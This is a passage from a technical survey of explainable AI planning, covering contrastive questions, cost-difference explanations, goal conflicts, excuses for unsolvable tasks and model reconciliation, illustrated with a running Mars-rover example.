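It then adds the fact (not-driven base ridge) to both the initial state and the goal. No action can make this fact true again, so a plan that includes "drive base ridge" can never reach the new goal. Other drives are unaffected because the goal doesn't mention their *not-driven* facts. The lowest-cost plan for the restricted model is:

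```
drive base plain      3
drive plain crater    3
sample                1
drive crater ridge    2
drive ridge base      2
```

The total is 11, compared with 9 for the original plan, so the answer is that avoiding this drive would cost 2 more.

The rover still returns by the ridge, because the constraint forbids only the drive from the base to the ridge. To avoid the ridge altogether, the operator can add a second constraint that forbids "drive crater ridge". The plan's cost then rises to 13, which is 4 more than the original. Users can keep adding constraints, or return to an earlier plan and ask something else. This also helps with questions that users cannot express directly in the model's terms, such as why a delivery takes so long. The user can move the delivery's start and end closer together, one constraint at a time.

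The validator in step 4 uses the original files, which contain no *not-driven* facts. Someone who has tested the original model carefully therefore doesn't have to trust the compilation to know that the hypothetical plan is valid. The validator doesn't check that the plan satisfies the constraint, but here a reader can see that "drive base ridge" is missing.

To force an action into the plan, the compilation makes the action add a *has-done* fact and makes the goal require that fact. To replace one action with another at a particular point, the program simulates the plan up to that point, applies the new action and plans again from the resulting state. The earlier part of the plan stays fixed, even if it no longer suits what follows.

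A hypothetical plan can reveal the purpose of an action that looks pointless. In a warehouse example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to prepare shelves and deliver two pallets. Tom prepares shelf 1 and then drives to shelf 2, where it has nothing to do. When Krarup and colleagues forbade this drive, the plan took 23.5 minutes instead of about 20. Without the drive, Tom blocks shelf 1, so Jerry can't deliver a pallet there and Tom has to do it instead.

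### Foils that the planner includes but doesn't use

Sometimes a plan satisfies the constraint without answering the question. Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019) asked in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* why Tom leaves a shelf without picking up the pallet there. In the hypothetical plan, Tom loads the pallet, immediately unloads it onto the same shelf and drives away. This plan takes 3.5 minutes longer than the original, but it doesn't show what would happen if Tom delivered the pallet.

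Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter compilation. It marks the facts that the user's action makes true, then marks the effects of later actions that rely on them, and requires a marked fact to achieve a goal. They used it to ask why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4. The new plan took 29 minutes. Tom prepared shelf 4, put a pallet down on it, picked the pallet up again and took it to the real destination. The first three actions each had a causal link to the goal but were redundant as a group, like the rover's loop from the base to the ridge and back.

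A hypothetical plan can also differ from the original in ways that have nothing to do with the question. In *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (2024), Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues reduce this problem for tasks with several agents. Their method enforces the property the user asked about while keeping the new solution as close as possible to the original.

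### Adding explanations to an existing planner

Cashmore and colleagues proposed building this method as a service that runs alongside any planner for PDDL2.1. The service takes the model, the plan and the question, creates the restricted model, and sends it to the planner the user already relies on. It needs permission to add constraints to the model, but the planner doesn't have to change. Because the service is independent of the planner, it can't explain how the planner searched or why it didn't find a plan.

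In Krarup and colleagues' version, the user selects a question type and an action from menus, because translating free text into a constraint was still an open problem. The program shows the plans side by side and uses colours to mark actions that are new, missing or at a different time. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) gives logical rules for comparing plans by cost and other qualities, and the results can then go into a spoken or written account.

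Each question requires another run of the planner, so Krarup and colleagues measured how much longer these runs took. They generated 840 questions at random for 12 competition problems and gave the planner POPF three minutes for each, or six for one especially hard problem. For each problem, the median increase in planning time was less than 4 seconds. The largest increase, 117 seconds, and the largest decrease, 245 seconds, both came from constraints on the hardest problem.

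These times measure how long POPF took to find its first plan, which may be a poor choice for comparing costs. They also leave out 86 questions for which it found no plan in time. In a second experiment, Krarup and colleagues added constraints one at a time, up to 12, to each of 30 problems. POPF could still solve 20 of the problems with all 12 constraints. When it failed, the cause was usually one difficult constraint rather than a gradual increase in difficulty.

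Sarwar extended the method to hybrid systems, in which quantities such as speed or fuel change continuously between discrete events. His thesis, which builds on work first published in 2020, also covers questions about the plan as a whole, such as why it isn't shorter or why an action occurs so many times. His tool repeatedly changes the constraint and replans, using bisection to search for the best plan the chosen planner can find.

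### When the foil gives a better plan

Adding a constraint can only remove plans. If C\*(Π) is the lowest cost of any plan for Π, then

C\*(Π × φ) ≥ C\*(Π)

A hypothetical plan that is better than the original therefore proves that the original wasn't optimal. Krarup and colleagues often found better plans on the harder problems in their experiment, even though the questions were random. The largest improvement cut about 85 time units from a plan that had taken 256. A constraint can help by steering the planner away from an unpromising part of the search.

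Asking why a plan uses one action rather than another is a useful test for someone who has to approve the plan. An expert who suspects that a step makes the plan inefficient can ask about that step and may get a better plan.

A higher-cost hypothetical plan is weaker evidence, because the planner may have missed a lower-cost one. If the rover's planner had answered the first question with a plan that uses the plain in both directions, the operator would have read that avoiding the drive adds 4 to the cost, when it adds only 2. We can confirm the figure of 2 by hand. Without the drive from base to ridge, reaching the crater costs at least 6, taking the sample costs 1 and returning costs at least 4. For larger tasks, establishing the exact cost difference requires a certificate of optimality for both the original and the restricted model. Otherwise, the result shows only that the planner found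 no alternative with a smaller increase.

### Finding the cause of a cost difference

An answer such as "It would cost 2 more" doesn't explain why the cost differs. In a second user study by Krarup and colleagues, some participants asked for the reasons behind the differences between plans. *Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to find these reasons. A program removes details from both the original and the restricted model until their best plans have the same cost, or nearly so. The removed details are a cause of the difference.

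In their example, a driver has to deliver meat to place B and cereal to place C, using either an ordinary truck or a refrigerated one. Driving from the depot to B and then to C takes 35 minutes. Going to C first takes only 25 minutes, but unrefrigerated meat spoils after 22, so the planner chooses the refrigerated truck and the shorter route. If the user insists on the ordinary truck, the delivery takes 35 minutes. When the program removes the spoilage rule, the ordinary truck can take the shorter route too. The explanation is that the ordinary truck would be just as fast if the meat stayed fresh for longer.

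There are usually many ways to make the costs equal by removing details. For this small problem, the program tried 585 combinations of details, and 489 of them worked. It ranked eight as equally good. The first of these it found was strange because it removed the fact that records which truck the goods are in, so the refrigerated truck could stay at the depot and keep the meat cold while the ordinary truck delivered it.

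In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) studied which explanations people prefer by asking participants to explain why a constraint had made a plan worse or a task impossible. The participants removed details from the problem in their explanations, but they tended to remove few, to account for the whole difference, and to avoid changing the original plan more than necessary.

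Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2026), turned two of these preferences into measures. Let C be the cost of the original plan and C_φ the cost of the hypothetical plan, and let C′ and C′_φ be the two costs after a change to the model. Then

convergence = 1 − |C′ − C′_φ| / |C − C_φ|
perturbation = |C − C′| / C

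Convergence is 1 if the change accounts for the whole difference, and perturbation is 0 if it leaves the original cost alone. For the operator's first question, where C = 9 and C_φ = 11, three possible changes give these results:

| Change to the rover's model | C′ | C′_φ | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make sampling free | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Let the rover use closed roads | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.22 |
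| Lower the cost of each road across the plain from 3 to 2 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Making sampling free doesn't explain anything, because both plans include one sample. The change to the roads across the plain has the best scores and gives the natural explanation that those roads cost more. But the team member who remembers the direct road might learn more from the second change, which shows that a closed road is forcing the rover to detour. The measures use only costs, so they can't account for what a particular person already knows.

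Searching for causes is slow because each change means solving two more planning problems. In the 2024 experiments, the first explanation took between 20 seconds and almost three hours to find. The 2026 version skips combinations that can't improve on an explanation already found, and first tries changes that keep the plan similar. On competition problems with random constraints, it found a first explanation in 218 seconds on average, compared with 323 without this guidance. That wait may be acceptable for a spacecraft team that spends hours planning one day of operations, but it is too long for a conversation.

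### When the planner returns no plan

A planner may fail to return a hypothetical plan because none exists or because it ran out of time. The 86 failures in Krarup and colleagues' experiment probably include both, though POPF didn't prove that any of the restricted problems was impossible. For one problem about scheduling a space station's crew, the original plan had only 12 actions, and POPF failed on all ten questions that removed one of them. Krarup and colleagues suggest that some of these actions may have been essential. Another 29 failures came from a problem that had taken POPF 245 seconds to solve without an added constraint, so many of those were probably timeouts.

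A timeout and an unsolvable task look the same to the user, so a program that reports a timeout as "the rover has to do this" can make an optional action seem necessary. For the rover, forbidding "sample" does make the task impossible, and an unsolvability certificate could prove it. The next step would then be to explain which requirements conflict.

Planning with numbers and continuous change is undecidable in general, so no program can determine in every case whether a plan exists. Sarwar's system tries to prove that a hybrid model has no plan within a chosen bound. Such a proof can rule out a timeout as the reason a planner found no plan, but a plan may still exist beyond the bound.

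## Explaining why no plan exists or why goals conflict

Suppose the operator also asks the rover to take a photo on the plain and place a beacon on the ridge. Each of these actions has a cost of 1, like taking the sample. The rover must still return to the base, but here its battery holds only 10 units of energy, and each action uses energy equal to its cost. The planner reports that no plan exists.

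The report that no plan exists is correct, and a machine-checkable certificate could prove it, but the operator still doesn't know whether to drop a job, fit a bigger battery or correct a mistake in the model. A more useful explanation would identify the conflicting goals, a change to the starting situation that would make a plan possible, or a necessary step that the rover can't complete.

### Minimal conflicts and corrections

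This table shows the least energy that each combination of jobs requires, including the return to base:

| Jobs | Best route | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon | To the ridge and back | 5 |
| Photo | To the plain and back | 7 |
| Sample | Out and back by the ridge | 9 |
| Sample and beacon | Out and back by the ridge | 10 |
| Sample and photo | Out by the ridge, back by the plain | 12 |
| Photo and beacon | To the plain and back, then to the ridge and back | 12 |
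| All three | Out by the ridge, back by the plain | 13 |

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, define two kinds of goal set that summarise such a situation. Let G be the set of all goals.

- A *minimal conflict* is a set C ⊆ G that no plan can achieve in full, although some plan achieves every smaller subset of C.
- A *minimal correction* is a set R ⊆ G whose removal makes the task solvable, although removing any smaller subset of R does not.

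The rover has two minimal conflicts, {sample, photo} and {photo, beacon}. The set of all three jobs is also impossible, but it isn't minimal because it contains both of these conflicts. The minimal corrections are {photo} and {sample, beacon}, so the operator can drop either the photo or both other jobs.

A correction must include at least one goal from every conflict, since any conflict it missed would remain. The minimal corrections are exactly the minimal sets of goals that meet this condition.

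Dropping the beacon wouldn't help, because the sample and the photo would still conflict, but an operator who saw only the conflicts might drop it because it appears in one of them. If the battery held 12 units, the rover could do any two jobs. The only minimal conflict would then be the set of all three, and dropping any one job would resolve it.

### Plan-property dependencies

Planners can also treat some goals as optional and return a plan that achieves only some of them. Suppose the plan includes the sample and the beacon, and the operator asks why it leaves out the photo. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, answer such questions by listing the goals that a plan would have to leave out if it included the one asked about. Here, any plan with the photo would have to leave out both the sample and the beacon.

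They call a yes-or-no feature of a plan a *plan property*. One property entails another if every plan with the first also has the second, where "every plan" means every plan that achieves the compulsory goals within the cost limit. For two sets of goals A and B,

all of A ⇒ not all of B

holds exactly when no plan achieves A ∪ B. The conflict {sample, photo} therefore gives "if the sample, then not the photo" and "if the photo, then not the sample". These statements depend on the battery, and both become false at 12 units.

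The operator would learn less from a hypothetical plan of the kind Krarup and colleagues use. If that plan included only the photo, the operator still wouldn't know whether another plan could include both the photo and the beacon. An entailment settles this because it covers all plans.

People also care how a plan reaches its goals. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, by Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, extended the method to properties of the whole plan, such as never entering a place or doing one thing before another. Users write these properties in a temporal logic. A program translates each one into a small automaton that follows the plan step by step, then adds the automaton's state to the planning task as extra facts, so that the property becomes an ordinary goal fact.

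Suppose the operator wants to keep the rover off the ridge because the ground there may be unstable. One extra fact can express this, much like the *not-driven* facts in the contrastive method. The requirement creates two new conflicts, because without the ridge, fetching the sample costs 13 and placing the beacon is impossible. Dropping the photo is no longer enough, so the operator must give up either the photo and the ban on the ridge, or the sample and the beacon.

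*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) gives an example with two delivery trucks and 11 desired properties. Six are about where packages end up and five are about how the trucks deliver them. Eight of the ten minimal conflicts involve at least one of those five. For instance, if the same truck has to carry packages 0 and 2, the red truck can't avoid the road between the café and the packing station. When a user's latest changes make the task unsolvable, the explanation can include only conflicts that involve a newly added property.

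### The cost of finding every conflict

The simplest way to find all the minimal conflicts is to run a planner on many sets of goals. A program can start with the full set and, whenever a set is unsolvable, test every subset with one goal removed. For the rover, this takes seven runs: one for all three jobs, three for the pairs and three for the single jobs. With *n* goals, there are up to 2ⁿ sets to test, which is 524,288 for 19 goals. The program can instead start with small sets and add goals, which is usually faster if even small sets are unsolvable.

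These runs repeat a lot of work because only the goals change. Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues search the possible states once and record which combinations of goals the search reaches. For the rover, the largest achievable combinations are {sample, beacon} and {photo}. The goals missing from each combination form a minimal correction, and the conflicts follow from the corrections.

The best earlier method found all the conflicts for 1,026 of 1,517 competition problems, and the best new one for 1,189, when the cost limit was a quarter of the best known plan's cost. With the limit at three quarters, the figures fell to 522 and 745, probably because a looser limit lets the search reach many more states.

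Answering a single question takes less computation. If the operator asks about the photo, the program can make the photo required and examine only the other goals. Each goal in the question halves the number of possible sets of goals.

Faster algorithms don't shorten the list of conflicts, which can grow exponentially with the number of goals. Fouilhé and colleagues tested their system on planning a family's afternoon, a task with 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections, which is more than most people would want to read.

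### Asking about conflicts in ordinary language

The system that Fouilhé and colleagues built lets users ask about conflicts in a chat. Language models handle the wording, while algorithms built on Fast Downward, a conventional planner, compute the plans, conflicts and corrections. The language models have four roles, all performed by GPT-4.1-mini (2025):

- The *question suggester* offers one to three questions, because users in a pilot study had trouble thinking of their own.
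- The *question translator* identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns.
- The *goal translator* turns a new goal, such as "never bring kids shopping", into a temporal-logic formula.
- The *explanation translator* puts the computed conflicts and corrections into words.

The system supports six types of question, which come from an interview with future users at a manufacturing company. The first two in the table apply when the operator insists on all three jobs, and the others when the current plan includes the sample and the beacon:

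| Question | What the system uses | Answer for the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the task unsolvable? | All minimal conflicts | The photo conflicts with the sample and with the beacon. |
| How can I make it solvable? | All minimal corrections | Drop the photo, or drop both other jobs. |
| Why is there no photo? | Conflicts between the photo and goals that the plan achieves | It conflicts with the sample and with the beacon. |
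| What if I insist on the photo? | The same conflicts | You lose both the sample and the beacon. |
| Can the rover take the photo too? | The same conflicts | No. |
| How can it take the photo? | Corrections that keep the photo | Drop both the sample and the beacon. |

Small changes in wording can mislead the operator. If the explanation translator wrote that the photo conflicts with "the sample or the beacon", the operator might think dropping one of them would be enough.

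Before answering a question that needs a computation, the system tells the user how it has interpreted the question. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions from a user study and found that the question translator had interpreted 91 correctly. Most of the errors were unnecessary requests for clarification or new questions that it treated as follow-ups. Treating a new question as a follow-up is more worrying because the explanation translator answers follow-ups without a new computation.

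The goal translator was switched off during the study, so it wasn't tested. The study also didn't measure whether the final answers matched the computed conflicts. As with causal links, a fixed template would be safer. The conflicts were computed in advance because finding them takes too long for a live chat, so a user who adds a new goal may have to wait.

### Changing the starting situation

Sometimes nobody is willing to drop a goal. In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) ask what would have to be different at the start for a plan to exist. For example, a household robot that can't tidy the kitchen table might report that it could if the kitchen door were unlocked. Such a change, which they call an *excuse*, can alter facts in the initial state or add objects, but it can't alter anything that could directly help to satisfy the goal. Otherwise, the robot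 could offer the excuse that the table wasn't already tidy.

For the rover with three jobs, one excuse is that the battery would have to hold 13 units instead of 10. Excuses can also expose errors in a model. In Fox and Long's truck problem with the misspelled word, an excuse could be that Paris would have to be accessible from Rome. Anyone who knew the model was meant to include this fact would then look for the mistake.

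Most unsolvable tasks have many excuses, and some are silly. In the earlier case, the rover has only the sample to fetch and rockfalls have cut off the crater. If the model stores each possible position as a separate fact, a program could add "at crater" without deleting "at base". The rover would start in both places, take the sample and satisfy the goal without moving. To prevent this, Göbelbecker and colleagues store a position as one variable with one value. The rover's final position is part of the goal, so an excuse can't change that variable.

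They then rank excuses by three standards:

- An excuse is *acceptable* if no smaller part of it would be enough.
- It is *good* if no better excuse explains it, or if the explanations go round in a circle.
- It is *perfect* if it has the lowest cost of all good excuses, according to costs that someone has assigned to the changes.

A robot in room 0 that has to enter room 1 illustrates the second standard. Door 1 is locked, and its key is in room 2. Door 2, which leads to room 2, is also locked, and its key is in room 1. The robot could enter room 1 if door 1 were unlocked. But it could unlock door 1 itself if that door's key were in room 0, so the key's location is a better excuse than the locked door. In general, good excuses involve facts that no action can change.

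This example also contains circular excuses. If door 2 were unlocked, the robot could fetch the key to door 1, enter room 1 and pick up the key to door 2. If the robot already had the key to door 2, it could unlock that door. Each excuse explains the other, so both count as good.

These standards don't always produce a sensible answer. After the rockfalls, the rover needs one way into the crater and one way out, and the model has a separate fact for each direction of each road. There are three ways in and three ways out, so nine pairs of facts would make the task solvable. Only three of these pairs reopen one road in both directions. The other six each reopen two different roads in one direction, for example from the ridge to the crater and from the crater to the plain. If every change counts equally, all nine excuses are perfect. The modeller could avoid this by using a single fact for each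 two-way road.

Göbelbecker and colleagues find an excuse by adding actions that change the initial state and allowing them only before the first ordinary action. Each change costs more than the whole ordinary plan could, so a planner that minimises cost makes only the changes it needs. Those changes are the excuse. If excuses can add any number of objects, no program can always determine whether an excuse exists. With a reasonable limit on new objects, the problem is as hard as planning.

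Göbelbecker and colleagues tested this method by deleting facts and objects from competition problems. A fast planner found most excuses in seconds, but they didn't always have the lowest cost. In one logistics problem, it found an excuse with a cost of 5.5 in about 1 second. A planner that guarantees the lowest cost took 29 minutes to find one with a cost of 4.5.

### A simpler version that already fails

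An excuse identifies a change that would help, but a person may still not see why the task is impossible without that change. *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a woman who orders one taxi for herself and three friends and learns that this is impossible. The reason is a new city rule that limits taxis to two passengers. A good explanation would include the rule and the fact that the taxi would have to hold three passengers at some stage, which is no longer allowed.

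Their method produces explanations of this kind in three steps:

1. Remove details from the model until the task becomes solvable, then find the least costly set of details to restore that makes it unsolvable again.
2. In a simpler, solvable version, find the *landmarks*, which are conditions that every plan must meet at some point.
3. Test the landmarks in order in the unsolvable version, and report the first one that can't be reached.

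Removing a detail deletes it from all preconditions, effects and goals, so any plan for the full task still works in the simpler version. If the simpler version has no plan, the full task can't have one either.

In the rockfall example, removing the facts about open roads lets the rover drive anywhere. Every plan must still bring it to the crater before it can take the sample. When the program restores the road facts, the rover can no longer reach the crater. The program can then explain that the rover can't get there because the roads are closed, without mentioning costs or other details.

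The method is less helpful when each subgoal is possible and only the combination fails. The rover with 10 units of energy can reach every place and do each job separately, so a program that tests only these single landmarks won't find an unreachable one. It then reports the final goal, and the operator learns nothing new. The two minimal conflicts explain this case better.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on 40 problems from eight domains, and it found an explanation for every problem within the 100-minute limit. The average time per domain ranged from 8 seconds to 34 minutes. They measured the length of an explanation by roughly counting the places in the model that a user would have to learn about. The average was 6 in a satellite domain, compared with about 44 for the full model. In a purchasing domain, it was 843 out of 881, so the method barely simplified the model.

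The method can also explain why a user's own suggestion is impossible. Sreedharan and colleagues add the suggestion to the task as a constraint and look for a landmark that the constrained task can't reach. This could help when a contrastive question has no hypothetical plan.

*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (Sarwar and Ray, 2025) applies a similar idea to systems with continuous change. In its example, another rover moves across a grid of 25 numbered cells, some of which it can't enter. It starts in cell 11 and must collect samples in cells 1 and 14, then finish in cell 25. Its battery holds 10 units.

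Their program first ignores the battery and lists every route up to a chosen length. It then finds the longest sequence of cells that all the routes visit in the same order, possibly with other cells in between. Between the start and the finish, this sequence is 6, 1, 2, 3, 8, 13, 14. The program then takes the battery into account again and checks whether the rover can reach each of these waypoints in turn.

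Cell 13 is the first that it can't reach. Most cells use 1 unit of energy per unit of time, but sampling cells use 2 and slopes use 3. If crossing a cell takes one unit of time, the rover needs

1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 11

units to cross the start cell and the first five waypoints. The program reports only cell 13, but an engineer can work out from this that the slopes in cells 3 and 8 drain the battery.

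The waypoints depend on the maximum route length. In a warehouse example, the program found six waypoints when it considered routes of up to 12 moves, but only four with a limit of 17, because longer routes went around the other two. A higher limit also requires more computation. For the rover, raising it from 12 to 20 increased the number of routes from 3 to 34,361, although the whole analysis still took less than 4 seconds.

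The method also needs a bottleneck that every route passes through. In two of the six domains Sarwar and Ray tested, the only cells or states common to all routes were the start and the goal. In those two, the program could explain only that the goal was unreachable, which was already clear from the "unsolvable" verdict.

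## Explaining a plan to someone who has a different model of the task

A plan can be the best one in the planner's model and still look foolish to someone with different beliefs about the task. The ridge plan looks like a needless detour to the team member who hasn't heard that the direct road is closed. Explaining the plan's causal links won't convince this person, because they already accept every link and are mistaken about a road the plan doesn't use.

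In 2017, Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan, Yu Zhang and Subbarao Kambhampati proposed in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that an explanation should correct the person's beliefs until the plan makes sense to them. This approach, *model reconciliation*, compares the planner's model with the *human's model*, which describes the person's beliefs about the task in the same form.

### Four differences about the rover

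Suppose the rover again has only the sample to fetch, but the two models now differ in four ways:

| | Planner's model | Human's model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct road from base to crater | Closed | Open |
| Tunnel from base to crater, cost 1 | Exists | Unknown |
| Driving through a tunnel | Requires a lamp | Requires no lamp |
| Antenna | Unfolded | Folded |

The rover has no lamp in either model, so the tunnel is useless and the ridge plan is still optimal in the planner's model.

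The 2017 paper compares models by breaking each one into a set of short statements, such as "the initial state contains *f*", "action *a* requires *f*" or "action *a* costs 2". An explanation E is a set of changes to the human's model, each making it agree with the planner's model on one statement. For simplicity, each row of the table counts as one change here, although closing a two-way road removes two facts.

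Let M^H be the human's model and C(π, M) the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if π is not valid there. C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. An explanation is *complete* if the plan is optimal in the updated human's model:

C(π, M^H + E) = C\*(M^H + E)

The table shows what the human would think of the ridge plan, which costs 9, after hearing various facts:

| What the human learns | Cost of the best plan in the human's model | Is the explanation complete? |
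|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | No |
| The tunnel exists | 3 | No |
| The road is closed | 9 | Yes |
| The road is closed and the tunnel exists | 3 | No |
| The road is closed and tunnels require a lamp | 9 | Yes |
| All four differences | 9 | Yes |

A true statement can make a good plan look worse. Someone who hears only about the tunnel will expect the rover to drive through it, take the sample and drive back, at a cost of 3.

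"The direct road is closed" is the *minimally complete* explanation, the smallest one that is complete. But it stops working if the human later hears about the tunnel. An explanation is *monotonic* if it stays complete whichever of the remaining differences the human learns. If D is the set of all differences, this means that

C(π, M^H + E′) = C\*(M^H + E′) for every E′ with E ⊆ E′ ⊆ D

The smallest monotonic explanation for the rover's ridge plan is that the direct road is closed and tunnels require a lamp. It leaves out the antenna, which doesn't affect the plan, and the existence of the tunnel. A listener might ask about the tunnel, but after learning of it would still judge the ridge plan best. Monotonicity covers only facts already in the planner's model, so the ridge plan would no longer be best if someone fitted a lamp to the rover.

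A minimally complete explanation isn't always part of a monotonic one. The 2017 paper gives the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. The human knows none of this and wonders why the robot tucks in its arm. Learning that moving requires a tucked arm is enough at first. But if the human then learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan seems to lack a step that lowers it. The smallest monotonic explanation consists of two other facts, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking in the arm lowers it.

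Two other kinds of explanation are easier to compute. One lists every difference between the models. This explanation is complete and monotonic but can be very long. The other lists only the differences that concern actions in the plan. For the rover, this list is empty, because the human is right about every action in the ridge plan and wrong only about the alternatives.

An explanation needs to establish less if the human asks about a particular foil, meaning an alternative plan. In *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) require only that the plan be valid and have a lower cost than that foil in the updated model. Suppose the human already knows about the tunnel but asks, "Why not take the direct road?" Telling them that the road is closed answers the question, but they may then ask about the tunnel.

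### Searching through models

To find the smallest complete explanation, a program searches through possible models instead of possible states. It tests the human's model, then models one change away, then models two changes away, and so on, until it finds one in which the planner's plan is optimal. It gives priority to changes that affect an action in that plan or in the plan the human expects. For the rover, the closure of the direct road is the only such change, so the search succeeds on its second test.

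To find the smallest monotonic explanation, the program starts from the planner's model and reverses the changes:

1. Replacing one statement with the human's version shows which differences matter. Reopening the road or dropping the lamp rule makes the ridge plan suboptimal, while removing the tunnel or folding the antenna doesn't.
2. The program discards every combination that includes a harmful replacement. Only one pair is left to test, the tunnel and the antenna, and it is harmless.
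3. The explanation consists of everything outside the largest harmless set, which here means the road and the lamp rule.

This takes six tests, including one of the planner's own model, instead of one for each of the 16 possible models.

Each test is itself a planning problem, so the search can be slow. In the 2017 Blocksworld experiments, the models had ten differences. The smallest complete explanations contained two or three changes and took 12 to 127 seconds to find. The smallest monotonic explanations contained three to five changes and took 5 to 18 minutes. In a separate test, the search for a complete explanation of one plan took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. The researchers created the human's models in these experiments by deleting preconditions and effects at random, so the results don't show how many differences a real person's model would have.

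A quicker test avoids solving each planning problem. It accepts a model if the plan is valid in it, every action in the plan has a causal link, and either the plan's cost has fallen or the human's expected plan no longer works. This test can stop the search too early. If the human already knew about the tunnel, the lamp rule alone would rule out the expected plan and pass the test, although the direct road would still look better than the ridge. On two logistics problems, the quicker search returned three changes, while a complete explanation needed five.

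Some difficulty is unavoidable. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, studied whether a complete explanation with exactly *k* changes exists when every action costs 1. Without the limit on size, the answer is always yes, because the human could hear every difference. With it, the question has this form:

there is a set E of *k* changes such that π is valid in M^H + E, and every action sequence shorter than π fails there

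Sreedharan and colleagues proved that finding a small explanation is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class between NP and PSPACE whose problems typically have a "there is" followed by an "every". This means it is among the hardest problems in that class. Under standard assumptions, it is therefore harder than finding a plan of limited length, which is NP-complete when the limit is about as long as the written plan, but easier than deciding whether a plan of any length exists.

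*Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) turns this structure into a game between two planners. The leader chooses the changes and carries out the plan. The follower wins by showing that the plan fails or by finding a shorter one. If the follower can't win, the leader's changes are a complete explanation. Sreedharan and Bercher also tried a version in which actions with several possible outcomes represent all the shorter plans at once.

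Sreedharan and Bercher tested these methods on 100 problems, each with five random differences in the initial state and a limit of 30 minutes. The game solved all 100, the version with uncertain outcomes solved 18, and an earlier method based on logic solved 70. Simple breadth-first search also solved all 100 and was faster than the game on most of the largest problems. On one set of air travel problems, breadth-first search took 50 seconds on average and the game took 328. They attribute this to the short explanations, which averaged between 1 and 3.6 changes, so the search rarely had to go far.

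### Explanations in logic

Model reconciliation can also explain claims other than "this plan is optimal". Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, represent the beliefs of the agent and the human as sets of logical formulas, KBₐ and KBₕ. Let φ be a claim that follows from KBₐ but not from KBₕ. An explanation adds formulas ε⁺ from KBₐ and removes formulas ε⁻ from KBₕ so that the claim follows:

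(KBₕ ∪ ε⁺) ∖ ε⁻ ⊨ φ

For the rover, φ could be "no plan costs less than 9". The explanation then adds "the direct road is closed" and removes "the direct road is open".

An explanation sometimes has to remove false beliefs from the human's model as well as add missing facts. A logical version from 2021 defined an explanation as additions only, although its algorithm removed formulas that contradicted the agent's. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati objected that a false belief can cause problems even if it contradicts none of the agent's formulas. If the human wrongly thinks an action has an extra, useful effect, a shorter plan will seem possible until someone corrects that belief.

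Vasileiou and colleagues also cover cases where the agent is unsure what the human believes. Each formula gets a weight, and a possible world ω has the probability

P(ω) = (1/Z) exp(sum of the weights of the formulas that are true in ω)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the only formula is "the direct road is open", with a weight of 2, its probability is e²/(1 + e²), or about 0.88. An explanation should then raise the probability of the claim and reduce the probability of a conflict with the human's beliefs.

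### Uncertain beliefs and several listeners

In their 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues deal with uncertainty about the human's model by marking some of its statements as possible. With *k* such statements, the human might have any of 2ᵏ models. The *robustness* of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it is complete.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the human already knows about the tunnel. The explanation "The direct road is closed" then has a robustness of 0.7. Adding the lamp rule raises the robustness to 1, which makes the explanation *conformant*, meaning it works for every model the human might have.

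A program can show that a plan is optimal in all 2ᵏ models by building only two. It resolves every uncertain statement in the way that makes the task easiest in one model and hardest in the other. If the plan is optimal in the easy model and valid in the hard one, it is optimal in all of them. For the rover, the easy model contains the tunnel and the hard one doesn't. With 16 possible models, this method took 292 seconds on average, while finding an explanation for each model separately took 936.

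The same method can produce one explanation for a whole team. It treats beliefs that everyone shares as certain and beliefs that only some people hold as possible. If one member of the rover team knows about the tunnel and another doesn't, an explanation that includes both the closure and the lamp rule satisfies them both. However, some people hear facts they didn't need. Separate explanations can be shorter, but the differences may confuse colleagues who compare them.

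Another option is to ask the human what they believe and let the answer determine what to explain next, as in the *conditional* explanations generated by Sreedharan and colleagues. Facts the human already knows can then be left out. But a question can also reveal information. A human who is asked "Do you know about the tunnel?" learns that there is one, so the short explanation is no longer enough even if they answer no. Asking about the lamp rule would have a similar problem, because the human could infer that there might be a tunnel.

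### Choosing a plan that people expect

A planner can change its plan instead of trying to change the human's beliefs. In *explicable planning*, it looks for a plan that is valid in its own model and close to optimal in the human's. The human needs no explanation if they would have chosen the same plan.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2018), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two approaches. Their algorithm chooses a plan π and an explanation E together. The plan must be valid in the planner's model M^R and optimal in the updated human's model. Among the pairs that qualify, the algorithm minimises

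|E| + α · (C(π, M^R) − C\*(M^R))

where |E| is the number of changes to explain and the bracket is the extra cost of the plan. The number α determines how much explaining is worthwhile to save one unit of cost.

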